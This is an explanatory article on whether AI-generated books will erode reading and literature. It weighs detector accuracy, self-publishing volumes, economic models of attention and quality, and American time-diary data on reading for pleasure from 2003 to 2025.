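# AI-generated text and the future of literature and reading

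## What the forecast claims and what "the end of reading" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of existing writing. When the American company OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could get a readable essay, poem or short story in seconds, and whole novels soon followed. Since then, some writers, scholars and critics have forecast that machines will produce so much text that human authorship and the habit of reading will die away. Others, many of whom write for pleasure, answer that people will keep reading and writing no matter what machines produce.

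Pessimism about reading predates AI-generated text. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, a 2025 editorial that urges writers to refuse AI outright, dates stagnant book sales and falling web traffic to well before ChatGPT. The cost of supply changed after 2022, and a book-length story that used to take a person months or years to write now costs almost nothing to produce.

Complaints about too much reading go back further still. In 1796 a writer in the journal *Sylph* complained that women young and old, rich and poor, were picking up a lasting habit of reading novels, and that "the depravity is universal", as quoted in Aeon's *What we think is a decline in literacy is a design problem*. In September 1889 the editors of *Lectura Popular*, a Catholic magazine for Chilean workers, declared that people now read more in a year than they once had in a hundred, and that they read so much it made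 them ill, according to First Things' *The Future of Reading*. Today's fear is that people will read too little. Reading survived the older alarms, but that is weak evidence about the new one, because every novel in 1796 still took someone a long time to write. George Orwell imagined removing that limit in *1984*, where a ministry mass-produces fiction with "novel-writing machines", as a writer in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) recalls.

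### How a machine-written book reaches a reader

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Training adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next word in passages that people wrote. To respond to a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Users who want a novel commonly ask for an outline, then for one chapter at a time, supplying the outline and a summary of the story so far with each request. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes online communities where people trade detailed instructions for turning a one-line premise into a finished book.

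A romance writer who goes by Coral Hart gets a draft from AI in about 45 minutes and then revises it, according to a New York Times report cited in Digital Watch's *Will AI turn novel-writing into a collaborative process*. Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies. That is at most about 250 copies a book on average, which may be a decent return when a book takes a few days to produce, though it would be a poor one for a year's work.

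Few publishers would take on 200 novels a year from one person, but self-publishing authors don't need a publisher's approval. They upload a file to Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, and Amazon lists the e-book almost free of charge and keeps a commission on each sale. Bowker, the company that registers ISBNs (the identifying numbers on books) in the United States, recorded 4.17 million new titles in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that about 84% of them, or more than 3.5 million, were self-published, 38.7% more than the year before. These figures cover titles of every kind, and Bowker does not record whether a person or a model wrote them.

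Many self-published novels are also available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay a flat fee to borrow its e-books, and Amazon pays authors from a common fund according to how many pages subscribers read. Because subscribers have limited time to read, each new book competes with all the others for that time.

### Four claims inside the forecast

People who predict the end of human writing usually make several claims at once, and any of these could hold while the rest fail.

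The simplest version of the forecast is that there will be more machine-written text than human-written text. Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English, named this outcome the "textpocalypse" in 2023, in the University of Maryland's *Prepare for the Textpocalypse*. Briefly's *In 2026, AI will outwrite humans* relays a prediction that it will happen in 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. That is well short of a majority, but the estimate covers every page online that month, including old ones, while the prediction is about new writing, where the share is presumably higher. Neither the prediction nor the estimate covers whether anyone reads this text.

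Some forecasters doubt that readers can recognise machine text and get past it. Amit Majmudar, in *AI and the Futures of Literature* (2024), imagines look-alike volumes clogging booksellers' recommendation systems until good books of any length struggle to get noticed. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports the results of Clementine Collett's 2025 survey of 258 published novelists. Some British novelists who took part in her research say they have already found books on Amazon under their own names that they did not write. This forecast concerns whether readers can find and trust human work, so it could come true even if every reader preferred human authors.

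Readers may also not prefer novels written by people. Ian Leslie's *Why AI will never supplant human novelists* describes a future in which readers type a few prompts and get a new novel at will, but argues against this forecast because models imitate what people have already written and have access to nothing but words. The novelist Tracy Chevalier expects price to be a large part of the reason readers choose AI novels, and compares human novels to hand-knitted jumpers that most shoppers pass over for machine-made ones. Joshua Rothman, in a *New Yorker* essay excerpted by Longreads, suggests that within a decade or so people may routinely start with an altered or summarised version of a text. Majmudar goes further and asks whether anyone will read at all once a would-be novelist can turn an idea straight into a film. Forecasters often treat these possibilities as the same, although someone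 who generates a new novel every night still reads a great deal, unlike someone who has switched entirely to video.

The remaining claim is that people will stop writing. Lionel Shriver expects many younger talents never to explore gifts that make no money, though Shriver attributes this less to AI than to a dwindling readership. Of the novelists Collett surveyed, 51% thought AI was likely to end up replacing their work entirely. They know the trade, but they also have a stake in it. Their prediction is about whether anyone will need their novels, which they could keep writing even if nobody did.

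### Four things "the end" could mean

Taken literally, the end of reading means that no one reads or writes literature. *Newsflash! The Novel's On Its Deathbed!* (Lalami, 2004) reproduces a 2004 television interview in which Philip Roth predicted that in twenty or twenty-five years, or between 2024 and 2029, people would not read novels at all. The prediction holds if the share of people who read novels falls close to zero, and fails if the decline levels off anywhere above that. *Why Reading Matters* (Newport) reports that 38% of American adults in 2022 had read a novel or short story in the past year, and all of them would have to stop by 2029 for Roth to be right.

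Roth later made a weaker prediction. *Coming soon*, in Maclean's, reported that by 2009 he expected a "cultic" readership, perhaps somewhat larger than the one for Latin poetry. He blamed screens, long before chatbots existed in their current form. Majmudar describes the same future from the writers' side, with novelists writing for other novelists much as harpsichord players perform for a small circle of people who love the instrument. If this is what "the end of reading" means, the share of adults who read literature each year should drop to a few per cent, and most of those left should be people who write or teach it. If the share settles at a quarter or a third, and most of those readers have no professional stake in books, the comparison with Latin fails. A decline in reading is compatible with either result, since nobody can tell from its rate where it will stop.

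Literature might also survive as a hobby but die as a paid profession. That will have happened if the number of people who make a living from books collapses while the number who write them holds up, but not if both hold up or both fall. The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, far below the minimum wage, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Low pay in 2026 therefore proves little by itself, and the evidence has to show a change since 2022.

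The end of reading could also mean that people read as much as before, but mostly machine-written texts. The best measure of this would be the share of reading time spent on such texts or, failing that, their share of sales and borrowings. More than half would count as evidence for this outcome, and a small or shrinking share as evidence against it. A count of titles is a poor substitute because some titles sell far more than others. Among 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of copies sold around launch. Sales records also miss novels that readers generate at home, which only chat logs or surveys would show.

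### The measures, and how they can disagree

Researchers measure reading in several ways, and the same change in habits can raise some measures and lower others. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, casual readers might gradually stop reading over ten years, while keen readers read more, choose shorter books, and borrow more of them through a subscription. Local authors might start using language models over the same period.

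| Measure | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate (adults who read on an average day) | 30% | 20% |
| Time per reader on that day | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Reading time averaged over all adults | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Books read in the year, per adult | 6 | 7 |
| Books sold | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Titles published | 10 | 100 |
| Copies sold per title | 400 | 36 |

A journalist in this town could truthfully report that reading had fallen by a third, stayed the same, or risen by a sixth, depending on the measure. Publishing has boomed, but the average number of buyers per book has fallen by 90%.

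The period a survey covers matters as well. A time diary, in which people list everything they did in one 24-hour period, misses someone who reads only on holiday. A recall survey, in which people report what they read over the past year, catches that person, but it relies on memory and counts one short story the same as fifty novels. What counts as "reading" matters even more. Rose Horowitch's 2026 *Atlantic* article "The End of Reading Is Here" reports that the share of American adults who read for pleasure daily fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Better Living Through Beowulf's *Lit vs. AI and Social Media's Barbarism* notes that the article also acknowledges that Americans read "more words than ever before" if messages and social media posts are included.

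### What AI detectors can and cannot tell

None of the measures in the table separates human books from machine-written ones. Researchers use AI detectors for that, which are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. Most detectors are themselves models trained on both kinds of writing. Pangram, the detector used in the main book studies, cuts a text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into an overall label. Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is, since language models favour likely words.

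A detector can flag a human text (a false positive) or miss a machine-written one (a false negative). *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested Pangram 4.1, the current version, on public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. The detector caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by a model and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people. That result implies a false-positive rate below roughly 3 in 10,000 for similar writing. One of the paper's twelve authors works for the company that makes Pangram.

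Not every detector does as well, and modest error rates can distort a count. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 books, and a detector catches 80% of machine-written books but also flags 5% of human ones. It will flag 80 of the first group and 45 of the second, so that 12.5% of the books look machine-written when the truth is 10%. Researchers who know both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

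which here gives (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction for their web estimate, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They had good reason to. One detector they tried, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of the machine text in a set of non-English samples.

Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero, a rival program, on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two programs agreed on 88% of the articles, but GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and only 10 of the second as AI. The choice of detector can therefore change an estimate considerably. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), GPTZero also scores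 prose from fine-tuned models, which have had further training on chosen texts such as one author's complete works, as more human than Pangram does.

The hardest cases are texts that a person wrote and a model then revised, because researchers have no agreed line between editing and writing. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a set of samples where the edit typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram's makers apply the AI-assisted label only beyond a certain amount of change. Where the line is drawn also affects the error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both programs falsely flagged very few essays when only their plain "AI" label counted as AI use, and many more when a "mixed" label counted too. The researchers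 could not measure how many machine-written essays the programs missed, because nobody knew for certain which applicants had used a model, and anyone who scans recent novels has the same problem.

A score of "40% AI" for a novel is therefore a program's estimate, not a count of the sentences a model wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) emphasizes this distinction. Pangram's makers also say that version 4.1 cannot judge AI translations, so its verdict on a translated novel may mean very little.

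## How more text could lead to less reading

Individual readers missed almost all new books long before AI could write them. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted roughly 100,000 new English-language e-books a month on Amazon between 2020 and mid-2022, or about 1.2 million a year. Someone who read 50 of them in a year would have read about 0.004%. Monthly releases had roughly tripled by late 2025, and at that rate the same reader would read about 0.0014%. Because the reader misses more than 99.99% of new books in either case, they would hardly notice the increase.

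More books have also coincided with more reading. In *The dawn of the post-literate society*, the columnist Marriott (2025) notes that Britain published 6,000 books in the first decade of the eighteenth century and more than 56,000 in the last. Over the century, reading spread from a small elite to the middle classes and then to the lower classes, partly because books had become cheap and plentiful.

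So anyone who expects more text to cause less reading has to explain how the extra text would hinder readers. Writers, economists and judges have offered several explanations, some much older than ChatGPT.

### Attention is finite

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known version of this argument in a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist (2015) quotes. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood now had many rabbits and therefore little lettuce. Simon reasoned that information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

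Reading takes time, and people have limited time for it, so as the number of texts grows, the average text will get less attention. That doesn't mean people will read less. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, each title lost most of its buyers, which gives authors reason to worry, but average reading time did not change. Reading would decline only if people spent some of their reading hours sorting through books they don't want, or gave up and did something else.

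Simon also pointed out that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and told friends to include their reading time when working out what *The New York Times* cost them. The same calculation applies to a novel. If an e-book costs $5 and takes eight hours to read, and the reader values an hour at $15, the full cost is $125, of which the price is only 4%. Making novels almost free to write therefore does little to reduce the full cost of reading them. A reader who gives up on a bad novel after an hour has lost $15 worth of time, three times the book's price.

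Simon thought people could cope with an abundance of information by using common sense and rules of thumb, such as his father's advice never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. He also proposed a test for new information systems. A system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An editor who reads a hundred manuscripts and publishes one passes this test. A language model used to write a hundred novels fails it, but would pass if it read a hundred and recommended one.

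### Filters might fail

In a 2023 University of Maryland essay, Kirschenbaum forecast a "textpocalypse" in which people could no longer sort machine-written text from the rest. The essay starts from a change made a week earlier, when OpenAI let programmers connect ChatGPT to other software, so a program could prompt the model and post the results without anyone typing. Kirschenbaum expected people to do this at scale because web pages can earn advertising money even if they offer readers nothing. The output would mix with search results and social media posts, and would end up in the training data of later models. If no filter could identify it, sensible readers would stop believing anything online.

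A small precedent came in June 2022, when someone connected an open-source model to the message board 4chan and it posted 15,000 mostly toxic messages in 24 hours.

The premise that no filter will work is doubtful. Kirschenbaum quotes an estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day, yet people still use email because filters stop most of the spam before anyone sees it. He accepted that spam filters more or less work but suspected that nobody would manage to filter machine-written prose as well. His suspicion now looks too pessimistic for text written entirely by a model, given how well Pangram did in the test by Desai and colleagues.

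But a working detector helps readers only if somebody uses it on their behalf. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content in their books but, as Reimers and Waldfogel note, does not pass this information on to shoppers. Readers do some of the checking themselves. The Substack essay *Don't Sleep on Readers* credits complaints on Goodreads, Reddit and Amazon with stopping a major publisher's edition of *Shy Girl*, a self-published horror novel.

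Kirschenbaum was also writing about the internet, not books in particular. He thought a human document online might become a rarity that people protect, like a calligrapher's pen strokes. If so, some people will still want human writing and may look for it in libraries and from publishers they trust.

### A model of entry and quality

A flood of new books can hurt or help readers to different degrees, depending on how many books there are and how good they are. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with an imaginary market in which every book has a quality score, where quality means whatever makes people buy it. Before language models, authors publish 200,000 books, whose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Afterwards, 1 million books come out, and their scores have the same spread but a mean of −0.5.

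The score of the book at any rank is approximately

score of the *k*th-best book = mean + *z*(*k* ÷ number of books)

where *z*(*p*) is the value that a draw from the standard bell curve exceeds with probability *p*. Before the influx, the 200th-best book is in the top 0.1% of 200,000, which gives a score of 3.09. Afterwards it is in the top 0.02% of a million. That puts it 3.54 above the mean, and since the mean is now −0.5, its score is 3.04.

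| | Before: 200,000 books | After: 1 million books |
|---|---|---|
| Average book | 0 | −0.50 |
| 95th-percentile book | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| 200th-best book | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 2,000th-best book | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| 20,000th-best book | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Books scoring above 2 | about 4,550 | about 6,210 |
| Share of books scoring above 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

According to the paper's caption, the 200th-best book improves, but with the paper's own numbers it gets very slightly worse. The break-even point is near rank 740. Books ranked above that get worse because the extra books don't quite make up for the lower average, while books ranked below it improve. The mistake doesn't undermine the paper's main findings, which fit the corrected figures better. In the Amazon data, Reimers and Waldfogel found no detectable improvement among the top 200 releases in a category each month, and clear improvement further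 down.

The example also lowers the average for all books, as if human authors had become worse writers too. A footnote in the paper allows for another possibility, that machine-assisted books are added to human books whose quality hasn't changed. Suppose the original 200,000 books keep their scores and another 800,000 are added with a mean of −0.625, which again makes the overall average −0.5. The score of the 200th-best book then rises from 3.09 to about 3.19. It can't fall, because the original top 200 books are all still on sale. The best books on offer can get worse only if human authors write worse books or fewer of them.

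The model leaves out the work of finding a good book. A reader with a perfect filter gains from the influx, which adds about 1,660 books that score above 2. A reader who picks at random would have had to try 44 books, on average, to find one that good, and now has to try 161. Most readers are somewhere between the two because they have recommendations, reviews and favourite authors to guide them, so the influx can be a small gain for some and a serious nuisance for others.

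The usual way of adding up the benefit to readers hides this. In the simplest version that Reimers and Waldfogel give, consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where δ is the quality of each book and Σ means adding up over all the books on sale. Since e^δ is always positive, every extra book raises the total, however bad it is. The formula has no term for an evening wasted on a dud, or for the reader who has had several such evenings and now distrusts any author they don't already know.

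### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

Distrust can shrink a market even when plenty of good products exist. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this with the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The seller knows whether the car is good but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

Akerlof's example, with dollar amounts added, starts with used cars worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. If buyers knew what each car was worth, every owner could make a deal that left both sides better off. But when buyers can't tell, a price of $1,000 attracts only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners whose cars are worth more than that to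 them stop selling, and the average remaining car is worth only about $563 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

Suppose a good novel is worth $10 to a reader and a bad one $2, and good authors stop writing if a copy sells for less than $6. If eight out of ten novels are good, a reader who can't tell them apart will pay up to the expected value of $8.40, so good authors keep writing. If ten bad machine-written novels are then added, only eight in twenty are good, the expected value drops to $5.20, and the good authors quit. Readers are left with bad novels at $2, although they would have paid $10 for good ones. Good authors quit once fewer than half the novels are good, because the expected value then falls below $6.

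Akerlof's lemons argument depends on readers being unable to judge what they are buying. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), found that people on average do no better than chance at telling AI-generated content from human work, but telling good work from bad is a different skill. Someone who enjoys a thriller without realising that a model wrote it has not bought a lemon, unless they wanted to pay partly for human authorship. For readers who do care about authorship, it is a hidden quality much like the state of a used car's engine, and Akerlof's argument applies fairly directly.

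Akerlof described how guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences protect markets. A brand works because a disappointed customer can refuse to buy it again. An author's name works the same way, as does a publisher's to a lesser degree. But a first-time novelist has no established name, and someone who publishes under 21 pen names can drop any that attract bad reviews. If the lemons argument is right, unknown human authors should suffer long before famous ones do.

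Reviews are the other obvious protection, but they are unreliable. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) used a language model to score 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight non-fiction categories. About 4.4% raised the suspicion that AI had written the book. For books about generative AI, the figure was 35%, though that was only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic prose, while others had evidence, such as an author who did not appear to exist. Half the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI, but it still averaged 4.1 stars, so a shopper who looked only at the rating would have missed the suspicion. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) adds that language models also make fake reviews easy to write, which could weaken this protection further.

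### Authors who lose their income and stop

In 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated text will discourage people from writing. Both cases concerned AI companies that had trained models on authors' books without permission. Judge Alsup, ruling on Anthropic, compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing works. Two days later Judge Chhabria, ruling on Meta, called that comparison "inapt" (the law firm Manatt recounts this in *Making Sense of the First Two—Often Contradictory, Sometimes Confounding—Gen AI Fair Use Rulings*). He reasoned that one person with a model can flood a market, while teaching a child to write adds only one more writer. In a passage the Authors Guild quotes, he expected this to "dramatically undermine the incentive for human beings to create".

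Chhabria was interpreting copyright law, but his argument extends to reading. If machine-written books take sales from human-written ones, authors earn less, those who need the money stop writing, and readers who want human-written books have fewer to choose from.

Lawfare replies that earlier alarms of this kind came to nothing. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in the early twentieth century that the player piano would end live music. That is a weak precedent, because a player piano still needed somebody to compose the tune. Authors' output since 2022 is better evidence. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already publishing before then have released more books since 2023. Judging by British authors' earnings, many of them never earned much anyway. Losing income could still slow them down, because a novelist who has to take a full-time job may need five years to write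 a book that would otherwise have taken two.

The last step, from fewer new books to less reading, is the hardest to believe. Someone who reads 50 books a year for 60 years reads 3,000 in a lifetime, and any decent library already holds more. If every author stopped writing tomorrow, readers would miss novels about their own time, but they would not run out of things to read.

### Stories made to order

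Readers might also turn away from human authors because a machine can supply exactly what they are in the mood for. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that people want more content than humans can supply, and that much of the appeal of AI output is how little effort it takes to get something that suits one's tastes. Text that is this easy to get doesn't have to be especially good to attract readers.

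*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a similar choice formally. Readers' tastes lie along a line, with one author at each end. Readers near either end find that author's work a good match, but neither author suits readers in the middle well. Readers can instead pay a platform to generate something customised, which takes some effort at prompting. All else being equal, readers whose tastes fall between existing authors gain the most from switching, and devoted fans gain the least.

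The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara argues in Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara on the Wild Card of AI* that a book is incomplete until somebody reads it, so readers decide what literature has to offer. If they decide that it matters whether a human wrote the text, AI fiction is "a non-starter". If they care only about the words on the page, writers have an existential problem that explaining what AI lacks won't solve. Vara would like readers to choose the human author but says the choice isn't hers to make.

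Vara has reasons to be unsure. Cooperman (2026) reports in *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* that when researchers trained a model on her published work and had it write passages for her unfinished novel, she preferred some of its versions to her own. In Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, her friend Mahajan, also a novelist, imagines choosing between a book she wrote and a machine-written one in her manner with less style but a better plot. He admits that he might choose the one with the better plot. He adds that if Vara had used AI for only a few sections, he wouldn't know and might not care.

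The best answer to all this came from Mitzi Rapkin, who interviewed Vara. They discussed a mother who would rather have AI write her child's bedtime stories from a few elements she chose. Rapkin said she wouldn't want to read her children only stories she could have created, because a book lets you enter someone else's mind. Someone who reads a story made only for them also has nobody to discuss it with. Leslie defends human novelists differently, arguing that models trained on their own output eventually produce garbage, so novelists will have to keep supplying new material. That would make human novels useful to AI companies without giving readers a reason to buy them.

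Vara's argument is conditional and does not predict what readers will choose. In 2026 she told a PEN America panel that not knowing the outcome is a strength, because people will decide it together. Even if they choose machine-written text, they might well read more overall, with human authors getting a smaller share of that reading.

### Losing the skill or the wish to read

Marriott gives the most direct account of how reading of every kind could decline. He argues that smartphones, which became common in rich countries in the mid-2010s, take up time people once spent on books and damage the concentration books require. People who read less get worse at it, find long books harder, and read even less. He cites a 40% fall in reading for pleasure in the United States over twenty years, a 2024 OECD report of literacy "declining or stagnating" in most developed countries, and a study in which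 American students of English literature could not understand the first paragraph of *Bleak House*. Marriott has since published a short book on the same theme, *The New Dark Ages* (2026).

Marriott's spiral doesn't depend on the amount of text in the world. He mentions AI only briefly, as one more thing that students have grown up with. Language models could still make the spiral worse, since a student who asks one for a summary of *Bleak House* gets no practice at reading Dickens. But that harm comes from the summary's convenience, and would be just as great if nobody had ever published a machine-written novel.

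Some of Marriott's critics object mainly to his tone, and their objections do not refute the statistics on reading. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* suggests that people who think everything is getting worse should check whether they are really worried about their own prospects. Open Thinkering's *Literate communities have always looked different to their critics* accepts that the statistics are alarming but sees the argument built on them as a moral one.

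The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. His American figure covers twenty years, and smartphones were widespread for only about half of them. Phones can explain the whole decline only if nearly all of it came in the second half, which researchers can check using time diaries. Television, longer working hours or changes in schooling might explain any earlier decline.

### What each argument predicts

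Most of these arguments can be true together, and several could be true even if people read as much as ever. If AI itself is reducing reading, total reading time should have fallen more since 2022 than it would have on the earlier trend, and the extra drop should be largest among people who use AI most or who buy in the markets with the most machine-written books.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
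|---|---|---|
| Attention is finite | Readers per title fall as titles multiply, while total reading time may not change | The typical title keeps its readers despite the influx |
| Filters fail | Readers abandon more books and retreat to authors and publishers they know; reading falls most in self-published e-books | Readers keep finding new authors they like in the most crowded genres |
| Buyers cannot tell good from bad | Prices and sales fall first for unknown human authors, and then the whole category shrinks | Total sales keep growing in categories full of machine-written books |
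| Authors lose income and stop | Earnings fall, and then established authors publish less | Earnings fall but authors publish as much as before |
| Stories made to order | A growing share of reading time goes to stories that people generate for themselves | Most people try it a few times and go back to books |
| Lost skill or wish to read | Fewer people read at all, especially the young; the fall speeds up as phones spread, and long books suffer most | Most of the fall came before smartphones, or is just as steep among people who rarely use them |

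## What time diaries show about daily reading

The American Time Use Survey is the best place to look for an extra drop in reading since 2022. It has run every year since 2003, so it covers almost twenty years before ChatGPT.

### How the survey works

The Census Bureau carries out the survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It picks households that have just finished a series of interviews about work, chooses one person aged 15 or over at random from each, and telephones that person once. The interviewer goes through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and asks what the person did and for how long. If someone did two things at once, the interviewer records only the main one. Coders then put each activity into a category, such as "reading for personal interest". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers reached about 6,100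 people in 2025.

The Census Bureau assigns each person a day of the week in advance, so people can't choose a flattering day to report. Half the interviews cover weekends, so statisticians weight the answers to count weekends as two-sevenths of the week.

Time diaries are also less prone than recall surveys to errors from faulty memory and boasting. People only have to remember yesterday, and nobody asks them whether they read. The day has to add up to 24 hours, so anyone who invents half an hour of reading has to take that time from another activity.

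Direct questions seem to produce higher figures than time diaries, even when they cover only the day before. Infoplease's *Daily Entertainment and Cultural Activities* lists survey results from April 2004 in which 35% of people said they had read a book the day before and 42% a newspaper. Time diaries from the same year found only 28% reading anything for pleasure. Boasting probably explains some of the gap. The rest may be real reading that the diaries record under other categories, such as reading for work or school, or reading a newspaper at breakfast, which can count as eating.

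If 16% of people read on an average day, though, the same 16% might read every day while nobody else ever does, or everyone might read about one day in six. Articles that call this the share of people who "read daily" are correct only in the first case. Because each person takes the survey only once, it can't show whether a falling rate means that some people have given up reading or that many people read on fewer days.

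### The decline from 2003 to 2023

*The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) combined the diaries of 236,270 people from 2003 to 2023, leaving out 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the interviews. Horowitch reported that the share of people reading on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, which are the highest and lowest points in the series. This is a drop of 43%, close to the 40% that Marriott cites.

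Bone and colleagues estimate that the share fell each year by 3% of the previous year's share. At that rate, it would fall from 28% in 2004 to about 15.7% in 2023 (28% × 0.97¹⁹).

Slightly more than half of the decline in daily reading since 2004 had happened by about 2010, several years before Marriott says smartphones became common. The National Endowment for the Arts' *How Much Time Do Americans Spend on Arts Activities?* (2024) pools several years of diaries at a time, which makes its figures steadier. It puts daily reading at 21.7% for 2009–11, 18.1% for 2017–19 and 16.5% for 2022–23.

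A change in the coding rules may exaggerate this early drop. Through 2006, coders counted Bible reading as reading for personal interest, and from 2007 they classed it under religion. Bone and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal, but it could be larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* shows that on an average day in 2025, 6.1% of people took part in religious practices, which include prayer as well as reading scripture. If a similar share did so in the 2000s, and a third of them read scripture and nothing else, the new rule would account for about two of the six percentage points lost by 2010, still leaving a substantial decline before smartphones.

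Average reading time was 23 minutes a day in 2004. Iyengar reports in *Federal Data on Reading for Pleasure* that it was still above 19 minutes in each year from 2013 to 2015. It fell to about 17 minutes in 2016 and stayed at roughly 15 to 16 from 2017 to 2023. The drop after 2015 fits Marriott's dates better, but the average had stopped falling about five years before ChatGPT appeared.

The one exception was the pandemic, when Americans averaged 0.34 hours of reading a day, or about 20 minutes, between May and December 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent reading for personal interest in 2020* (2021). The increase was gone by 2021. Bone and colleagues concluded that the pandemic's restrictions brought no large increase in reading, but they compared 2019 with 2021 and so missed the rise in 2020.

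### Fewer people reading, for longer

Average reading time is the product of two numbers:

average time per person = participation rate × time per reader

Multiplying them out shows where the lost minutes went.

| | Early 2000s | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 28% | 16% | 16.1% |
| Time per reader | 83 minutes | 97 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time per person | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |

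If readers in 2023 had still averaged 83 minutes, the lower participation rate would have cut the overall average to about 13 minutes. Longer reading times added back a little over two minutes, about a fifth of the loss. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, by contrast, keen readers made up for all the reading that casual readers gave up.

The rise in time per reader doesn't prove that anyone is reading for longer. Suppose three people read for 20, 80 and 150 minutes, an average of 83. If the first gives up reading, the average for the other two is 115 minutes, although neither has changed their habits. The average also rises if people give up ten minutes of reading before bed but still spend Sunday afternoon with a book.

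The average also overstates how long most readers read. Bone and colleagues found that half of those who read on the diary day in 2023 did so for 60 minutes or less, while a minority with very long sessions pulled the average up to 97 minutes. One person in six reading on any given day is still far more than Roth's "cultic" readership, though a small group of enthusiasts may be growing in importance.

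### Which groups read less

Bone and colleagues found that gaps in daily reading by race, education and income had widened since 2003 as reading declined, while the gap between women and men showed no large change. In 2023, Black Americans were 49% less likely than white Americans to read on a given day. People with postgraduate education were 2.79 times as likely to read as people with no more than a high school education, and the highest income group was 1.47 times as likely as the lowest.

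Highly educated people also read less than they used to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Time Spent Reading* uses the same diaries to compare 2003 with 2018. Daily reading fell from 39 minutes to 28 among people with advanced degrees, and from 18 minutes to 8 among people without a high school diploma. The gap between the groups barely changed, from 21 minutes to 20, but people without a diploma lost more than half their reading time. In 2003, people with advanced degrees read about twice as much as people without a diploma, and by 2018 they read three and a half times as much.

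People under 25 were the only age group whose average reading time did not fall between 2003 and 2018, which is surprising because on Marriott's account the young should show the steepest fall. The share of 15- to 24-year-olds who read on an average day was 9.4% in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People age 65 and older more likely than younger people to read* (2018), and 11.9% in 2022–23, according to the National Endowment for the Arts. Among people aged 65 and over, the share dropped from 38.3% to 29.5% over the same period.

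Even so, people aged 15 to 24 averaged only about 10 minutes of reading a day in 2025, while those aged 65 and over averaged about 32, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). Bone and colleagues suggest that each generation may read less than the one before. If so, part of the fall among older people comes from lifelong readers dying and people who never read as much reaching 65. The habit would have weakened decades earlier, when those people were young, and would only now be showing up in the diaries.

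Reading with children, which the survey counts separately, did not change. Only 2% of people did it on an average day in 2023, for an average of 28 minutes, although 21% of people in the study had a child under nine with them on the diary day. The 2023 figure is based on 200 people, so a modest rise or fall could have gone unnoticed.

### What the diaries miss

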